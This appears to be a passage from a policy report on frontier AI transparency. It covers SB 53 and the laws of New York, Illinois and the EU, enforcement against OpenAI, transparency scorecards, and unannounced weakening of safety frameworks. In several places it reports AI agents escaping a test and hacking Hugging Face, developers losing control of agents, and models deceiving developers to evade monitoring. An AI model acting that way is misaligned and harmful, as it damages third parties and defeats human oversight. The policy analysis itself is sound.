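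Staff could fill some of these gaps, but SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to the press. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer outside the safety team can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a breach of SB 53. But SB 53 does not protect that engineer for reporting a serious danger that breaks no law.

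### What counts as an incident

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

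Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. If a thief copied a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt or the damage was catastrophic. The act's whistleblower provisions use a broader definition that also covers theft that only damages property.

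In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the event did not meet the threshold. This is easy to understand for the parts of the definition that require an injury or a catastrophe. The part about deception is harder to apply, because it depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and on what the test was meant to provoke. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that it had been a mistake to settle for a narrower law than SB 1047, his earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

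The system for receiving reports was also slow to start. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, noted early in 2026 that the Office of Emergency Services had published contact details but not yet its official reporting system. The guide also pointed out that the act never defines "discover", even though discovery starts the 15-day reporting period.

### New York and Illinois

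New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds for large frontier developers. These developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Universities doing academic research are exempt. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

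Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Its other main requirements, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans, are that developers publish a safety framework, regularly send the state summaries of the risks of internal use, and report critical safety incidents to the emergency agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. The act borrows many of these requirements from the two earlier laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

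An audit directly addresses the problem that outsiders cannot check a company's claims. But a compliance auditor can only establish whether the company did what the law and its own framework require, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, including its whistleblower rules, but the framework and audit duties do not begin until 1 January 2028.

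The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because developers of leading models operate in all three states. For a company that must report an incident to both New York and California, New York's 72-hour deadline would then matter more than California's 15-day one.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act has lower thresholds and no revenue test. In its guidelines, the European Commission suggests 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties.

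Heavier duties begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Above that level, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the exemptions for openly licensed models no longer apply. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold. The Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based.

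The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Its signatories send the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model that poses systemic risk. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. European disclosure therefore goes mainly to a regulator, while California relies more on public documents. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a provider cannot find a qualified one. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it meets its legal duties.

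The Code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger "small mid-caps", and they may be excused from some reporting. This relief is less definite than in California, where a small company can tell from its revenue which duties it has. In Europe, a small company whose model passes 10^25 operations has the same basic duties as Google and has to find out how far the AI Office will relax them.

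Incident reporting has a similar weakness in the EU and the US. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, argues that the duty to report depends entirely on this definition and that it is uncertain which incidents the definition covers. It notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a software repository. It recommends interpreting the duty according to its purpose and giving companies stronger reasons to report voluntarily. A definition that requires serious harm excludes most near misses, which are the incidents regulators could learn from with the least harm done.

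| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Same thresholds as California | Large frontier developers | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, whatever their revenue |
| Relief for others | Frontier developers with less revenue publish only basic facts and face no civil penalty | Developers with less revenue fall outside the main duties; universities are exempt | The main duties apply only to large developers | Models below 10^25 have lighter duties; the Code offers smaller companies simpler compliance |
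| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the Code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | The company describes its use of third parties | No required audit | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, from January 2027 | No, from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Yes, with a grace period until August 2027 for models released before August 2025 |

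The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

Compute thresholds are hard for outsiders to check in both places, because leading companies keep the training details of many models secret. If a company publishes nothing, readers may be unable to tell whether it is breaking the law or is not covered by it. SB 53 partly acknowledges this problem by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

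### Enforcement so far

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, but not under SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state alleges a public nuisance and violations of its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. That law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, while SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The state also wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

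Part of the state's case is that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote that the extent of the violations is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", as quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The office had also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, but the company had not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta's general investigative powers have therefore mattered more in this case than the reporting system that SB 53 created.

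OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. In *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, its spokesperson told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singles it out for something every major laboratory has found. No court has yet ruled on the claims. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

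### Proposals to strengthen the California law

The fullest assessment of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It presents the act mainly as a way to produce evidence. AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule may soon be out of date, but waiting could leave the public exposed. The act therefore leaves companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence behind them, while government checks what they say. *Trust but Verify* calls the act "a critical first step" and notes that New York and Illinois have already copied much of it.

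They also think California still needs to find better ways to evaluate models and assess companies, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Much depends on choices the state is making now, such as which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials sort incoming reports.

Singer and colleagues rate SB 53 more favourably on verification than its text justifies. The act requires no audit, and the Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no express power to examine the evidence behind them. For now, the act does much more to require disclosure than to verify it. The authors knew the subject well, but some people involved in the paper have since joined organisations with a stake in it. One author now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and an adviser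 to the project has joined OpenAI.

OpenAI asked California for a stronger law on 22 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around internal controls. Such a rule would address what went wrong in July, but the wording that Engadget quotes covers only monitoring for serious incidents, not reporting them, so it would not by itself close the gap in the definition.

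Engadget calls the statement a reversal and says that OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024, but that year's bill was SB 1047. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking for state rules to match federal and international ones and warning about the cost of a patchwork of rules, but the letter did not name SB 53. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* therefore describes the statement as a change of emphasis, not the withdrawal of a documented objection.

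### Federal bills

No US federal law requires frontier developers to disclose what the state laws cover. President Donald Trump's administration tried to override state AI laws by executive order in December 2025. In June 2026 it set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators, and the order expressly ruled out treating the scheme as compulsory licensing, according to the Hoover Institution. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says the administration went beyond the voluntary scheme that month, when it effectively restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The White House's SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before Illinois requires audits.

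Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This claim fits the American state laws, which mostly require companies to describe their practices and follow them, but it fits the AI Act less well, because the Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks as well as report them.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four others, would require developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by licensed independent organisations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July text, explains that the bill addresses a weakness in California's revenue test by also counting what a company spends on developing AI. This brings in laboratories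 with modest revenue and very large budgets. The analysis cites Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with a valuation of $32 billion and about 320 words on its website. A company would also enter the heavier tier on the day it crossed the threshold, not after the end of its financial year. The official who runs the scheme could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

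The July bill would have replaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Trahan's office, quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By December that idea had lost support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two new proposals. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and all would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

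The proposals differ most in who would check the companies' claims. The FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent organisations, and the MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any use, internal or external. It would also require models to meet safety standards set by the government, while the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding standards.

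Giving government evaluators access to internal models would come closest to the conditions under which Grossman and Milgrom expected firms to tell the truth, because companies could no longer count on their claims going unchecked. Evaluators could also examine models that companies never release, for which California receives only a summary. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Congress would also have to pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, or the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

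## What scorecards of published information show

Some researchers and non-profit groups check every company's public documents against the same list of questions and publish the results as scores or grades. Their scorecards cover more topics than the new state laws. California's SB 53, for instance, does not require a company to publish how much energy it used to train a model or how many people use the model, but the scorecards cover both.

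### One hundred yes-or-no questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford and other universities, has scored companies since 2023 on what they disclose about one flagship model each. "Foundation model" is another term for a general-purpose model that other products can build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

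One indicator asks what the model cost to build. IBM earned the point by reporting that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Google did not earn it, because it replied that the figure would expose confidential business information. A company can earn some points without giving the information itself. For example, a company that rents its computers and doesn't know how much energy they used can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does know.

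In 2025 the team asked 23 companies to write a report covering all 100 indicators, and seven did: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic and SpaceXAI, using public documents it searched for with help from an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude. The other ten companies received no score. Companies' reasons for declining included that they did not see themselves as AI developers and that their staff were too busy.

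Two team members then scored each indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. All 13 companies could dispute their scores. On average, they clarified or added to their answers on 19 indicators and gained almost 10 points. A score therefore partly measures how much staff time a company is willing to spend on the index.

### Who discloses what

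The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. Scores in 2025 ranged from 14, for SpaceXAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, to 95 for IBM, the highest score in the index's history. The table shows IBM and the large American developers.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Model scored in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Granite 3.3 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Claude 4 |
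| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Gemini 2.5 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Nova Premier |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | o3 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Llama 4 |
| SpaceXAI | – | – | 14 | Grok 3 |

IBM earned every point for what goes into a model and met six indicators that no other company met. It sells mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build on it and so have reason to ask how IBM made it. IBM also had less to lose because Granite cost a small fraction of what a leading model costs, so the details of how it was made are worth less to competitors. IBM's score of 95 proves that a company can answer nearly all the questions, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI could do so with as little loss to its business.

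The large developers were less open and more alike. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all scored between 31 and 46, and Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

Companies disclosed most about the rules and tools they give to customers. On average, they earned 75% of the points for safeguards that customers can apply, and 69% each for the release process and acceptable-use policies. They earned only 15% for the properties of their training data, 25% for data on how people use the model and 26% for computing power. Developers of the models that probably took the most computing power to train revealed the least about how much they used.

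Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their models. Only IBM gave outsiders what they needed to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers could not tell how much of a high score came from memorization.

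### How much of the 2025 fall is real

The average score fell by 17.2 points in 2025, but almost two-thirds of the fall came from a change in the list of companies. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only 6.1 points, from 55.3 to 49.2. The other 11.1 points arose because five companies with an average of 62.6 dropped out and four with an average of 21.5 joined.

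Stricter indicators explain part of the remaining 6.1 points. Wan and colleagues kept nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point by clearly describing several of its model's capabilities, even if the description was incomplete. In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for. When Stanford University (2025) announced the drop, it asked readers to keep the new criteria in mind.

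Companies also cooperated less. The share that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered their scores, because companies can disclose new information in these reports. Much of the improvement in 2024 came from such disclosures. The team had searched for public information for the first edition. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), it asked companies for reports instead, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

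Some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Meta had previously reported both the type and the number of chips it used, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type and the total hours. It also published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. These examples are more convincing than the change in the average because they compare the same company's answers to much the same question.

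Only rescoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators would show how much of the 6.1-point decline is real. Transparency probably fell modestly overall, with large falls at Meta, Mistral and OpenAI and large gains at IBM and Writer. A separate study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), also suggests some decline, finding that developers' own reporting on social impacts was sparse and had worsened over time on bias and environmental effects. Developers told its interviewers that they often gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped sell a product or a law required them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also describes a fall in transparency in 2025 after a rise the year before, but this matches the transparency index so closely that it is probably not separate evidence.

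The latest edition was published in December 2025. It describes models that companies have since replaced, and its scores predate SB 53. Wan and colleagues matched their questions about training data to the summary that the EU now requires, so a new edition could show whether European law has worked. They expect scores on training data to rise.

### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and measures how responsibly companies behave. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators. Ten indicators cover information sharing, nine current harms and six risk assessment. Four each cover safety frameworks, governance and preparations for AI that could exceed human abilities.

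Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight each indicator deserved. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each of the six areas, then averaged the six results.

No company scored higher than a C+. Anthropic scored 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, ahead of OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32) and SpaceXAI (0.65), which failed. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text, but the C matches the cut-offs it used for the other companies.

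The institute also sent the companies 35 questions on topics they seldom publish information about, such as whistleblower protection, outside testing and internal deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, nor did SpaceXAI, although it had answered the previous questionnaire. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after "some period of broad internal use". No other company explained how its outside tests related to internal use.

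Anthropic (B+), OpenAI (B-) and Google DeepMind (B-) got their best grades in information sharing. The other six companies got between D+ and D- in this area. Only Anthropic published both its system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a released model) and a specification of how the model should behave. OpenAI published a specification, and SpaceXAI published some of its prompts. The remaining six, including Google DeepMind, published neither. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy.

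In this area, the panel complained most consistently that companies' conduct did not match their leaders' public statements. It considered the gap widest at Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The panel said that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, speaks openly about the risks while Google is "largely uncooperative on policy".

### What happens after release

A third scorecard covers what companies publish once people are using their models. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 providers. According to *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026), the providers include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the report divides four broad practices into 19 activities. It compares the companies that lead on each practice with the rest of the field.

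| Practice | Progress by leaders, 2025–2026 | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on usage | Significant | Limited or moderate (the summary gives both) |
| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and violations of usage policies | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The public now knows more than ever about how people use AI models and how the models might affect jobs, but it doesn't know how often they cause harm. Providers report the child sexual abuse material they find, for example, but outsiders cannot tell how common other kinds of misuse are. Some companies voluntarily report security incidents but often overlook wider harms to users. Companies report environmental effects in different ways, so Partnership on AI wants common standards.

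The report warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws, such as California's SB 53, increasingly lead companies to share information privately. A regulator may learn more as a result, but customers, researchers and the people a model harms do not.

### Where the scorecards agree and differ

All the scorecards show that a few companies disclose far more than the rest, and that companies reveal more about what their models can do than about the harm those models cause. Their findings on usage differ, perhaps because they were done at different times. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that no company published detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model, although they praised Anthropic for analysing a million conversations. By 2026, Partnership on AI saw significant progress among the leading companies.

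Partnership on AI groups companies instead of ranking them, but the other two scorecards can be compared directly. The table adds a count of the 17 transparency indicators that deal with risks, safeguards and monitoring after release.

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 (of 100) | Indicators on risks, safeguards and monitoring (of 17) | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, information sharing |
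|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 11 | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | 35 | 12 | 2.28 | B- |
| Google (DeepMind in the AI Safety Index) | 41 | 6 | 2.01 | B- |
| Meta | 31 | 3 | 1.32 | D+ |
| SpaceXAI | 14 | 0 | 0.65 | D |
| Amazon | 39 | 9 | not graded | not graded |
| IBM | 95 | 16 | not graded | not graded |

Google scores higher than OpenAI on the transparency index but not on the AI Safety Index, mostly because the two indexes measure different things. Google disclosed more about where its training data came from, which has little effect on AI Safety Index scores. On the 17 indicators closest to safety, OpenAI scored twice as many points as Google. DeepSeek also does better on the transparency index, where it earns points for describing how it built its model, than on the AI Safety Index, where it loses points for lacking a safety framework.

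IBM does not appear in the AI Safety Index because the Future of Life Institute mainly chooses companies with the most capable models. A government worried about dangerous capabilities would therefore learn more from the scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while IBM is more relevant to a government that wants to know which developers explain their products well.

### Weights, judges and sponsors

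One objection to the transparency index is that it weights every indicator equally. Publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies did, earns as much as publishing the results of risk tests. The weighting affects the ranking. On the 17 safety indicators alone, OpenAI moves ahead of Anthropic, and Amazon ahead of Google. Wan and colleagues publish each company's report and break the scores down by subject, so readers can apply their own weights.

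In the AI Safety Index, by contrast, each expert chooses their own weights and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the seven experts disagreed or whether one harsh grader pulled an average down. The institute acknowledges that panel members' backgrounds affect their judgement, and that letting them set the weights makes the grades less consistent. It responds that the experts are independent specialists who apply absolute standards, and it publishes the evidence they saw.

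How the institute weighs its six areas does not affect the order of the leading companies. In every area, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's. The judgements behind the grades are more open to dispute. For example, reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, but the company's 2025 letter to Governor Newsom did not name the bill.

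The Future of Life Institute, which sponsors the index, is also a party to the debate. It wants companies to restore their promises to pause development, and one member of its panel leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Of the ten indicators on information sharing, one records whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire. Another records whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. That indicator measures a company's opinion more than its openness. If all indicators in an area counted equally, these two would make up about 3% of the overall grade, too little to explain the large gaps between companies.

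The institute's main defence is that it leaves the grading to outsiders, whom it chose partly because they had no conflicts of interest. It also says its staff searched for evidence in the same way for every company. But the institute chooses the panel and the indicators and prepares the evidence, so the panel is not fully independent of it.

The other scorecards have ties to the industry. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* describes the organisation as a community that includes industry groups, academics and charities, and people from industry helped develop the practices it measures. Percy Liang, who co-wrote the transparency index, co-founded the company Together AI, and his co-author Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. The team declares these ties in its paper, adding that the scores were final before Klyman left and that a colleague reviewed his work.

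### Whether the statements are true

A company can earn as many points for a false statement as for a true one. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index each got a point for describing how they protect their models from theft. The scorers could see that each description was specific enough, but not whether the company had put the measures in place or whether the measures would stop a thief. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful.

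Accurate but misleading statements, like the hypothetical company Alder's figure for its review queue, are just as hard for scorers to catch. Some evidence in the AI Safety Index is stronger because it comes from outside groups' safety tests of released models, or from news reports and court cases.

A company's silence is also hard to interpret. The institute says that it often cannot tell a company with poor safeguards from one that has good safeguards but doesn't describe them. An earlier study found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the White House to secure their models against theft had published nothing about how they did so. When Wan and colleagues asked about these protections the following year, some companies described theirs publicly for the first time, though they may have had them all along.

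## How safety frameworks change between versions

A scorecard grades a safety framework as it stood on one date, but the company can change the framework afterwards. METR lists plans for periodic updates among the common elements of companies' frameworks. Updates make sense while the technology changes so quickly, but a company can also use them to drop promises that have become inconvenient. In July 2026 the AI Safety Index accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

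To find out what a company has dropped from its safety framework, readers must compare two long documents line by line or rely on the company's own account of the changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares versions of Google DeepMind's and SpaceXAI's frameworks, and argues that without change logs outsiders cannot tell whether a company has adapted its framework or weakened it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, measures how much the companies' own accounts leave out.

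### Tracing the commitments

Twelve companies had safety frameworks, and Zhu collected every public version. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia had issued only one version each. The other seven companies had made 19 revisions in total. Five of these, all by Anthropic, came with a redline, which marks every edit to the text. Zhu traced 12 others, of which eight came with some other account of the changes and four, all by SpaceXAI, came with none. The results exclude the remaining two, early revisions by Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

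The study tracks individual commitments, which are any statements in which a company binds itself to do something, however weakly, from "we must" to "we may". Zhu matched each commitment in the older version with its counterpart in the newer one and then looked for new ones, for a total of 710 commitments. An existing commitment could stay the same, become stronger or weaker, disappear, or move to another document. If it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weaker.

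A change to a safety framework is material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, as is dropping an item from a list that begins with "including", but rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not.

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account (a change log, announcement or press release) would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

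| Code | Example | What the company told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | In 2026 Meta stopped ruling out the release of "high" risk models and allowed it if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. | Its change log gives the old rule and the new one. |
| Partly announced | In 2026 Microsoft promised to discuss improvements to its framework every 12 months, not every six. | It was "adjusting the update cadence" to fit regulations. It did not mention the direction. |
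| Silent | In 2025 OpenAI dropped a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, and left outside evaluation to its own discretion. | None of the 12 items in its change log mentions this. |
| No account | In June 2026 SpaceXAI dropped a numerical limit on how often a model may lie in a test called MASK, and promised a general judgement of whether risks are acceptable. | Nothing |

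The silent revision rate has two forms, which differ in how they treat partly announced changes:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

When Anthropic moved from version 2.2 of its framework to version 3.0 in February 2026, it made 86 material changes. It fully announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 67% if partly announced changes count as unannounced, and 31% if they don't.

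### What companies changed and what they announced

Across the eight revisions that came with an account of what changed, companies clearly announced only 140 of 392 material changes. The strict rate, the share of changes not clearly announced, is 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). The lenient rate is 30%, because it excludes changes for which the company named the type of commitment it had altered but didn't say how. These make up about a third of all changes.

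| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened, removed or moved, as a share of changes to existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | List | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 (2025) | List | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
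| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (2026) | List | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | List | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 (2026) | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| SpaceXAI, four revisions (2025–2026) | None | 88 | – | – | 65% |

Lists did slightly better than prose, with a strict rate of 61% against 70%, but there were so few revisions that the gap could easily be chance. Zhu also found that companies that listed more items were silent less often. This evidence is weak too, because Microsoft and OpenAI both listed two items for every seven material changes but had strict rates of 86% and 57%, respectively.

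Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Including the 173 new commitments, a third of which are in Meta's 2026 revision, lowers that share to just under half. Neither figure shows whether a framework became weaker overall, because a simple count gives a minor new procedure the same weight as a promise not to release a dangerous model.

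Companies mentioned weakenings about as often as strengthenings but described them more vaguely. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%.

Google DeepMind changed its threshold for automated AI research between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its safety framework. Under version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it could speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024, or had already done so. Under version 3.0, someone must have used the model to speed up progress, and the comparison is with unspecified "historical rates". Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, so readers would know to look at the thresholds but would probably expect them to be more exact.

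### Anthropic's largest rewrite

Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy at length, but the explanation left out much of what changed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the earlier policy set capability levels and the safeguards each one required. If a model in training became too capable for the security in place, Anthropic would pause.

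Version 3.0 dropped that general promise (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, CNN). Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

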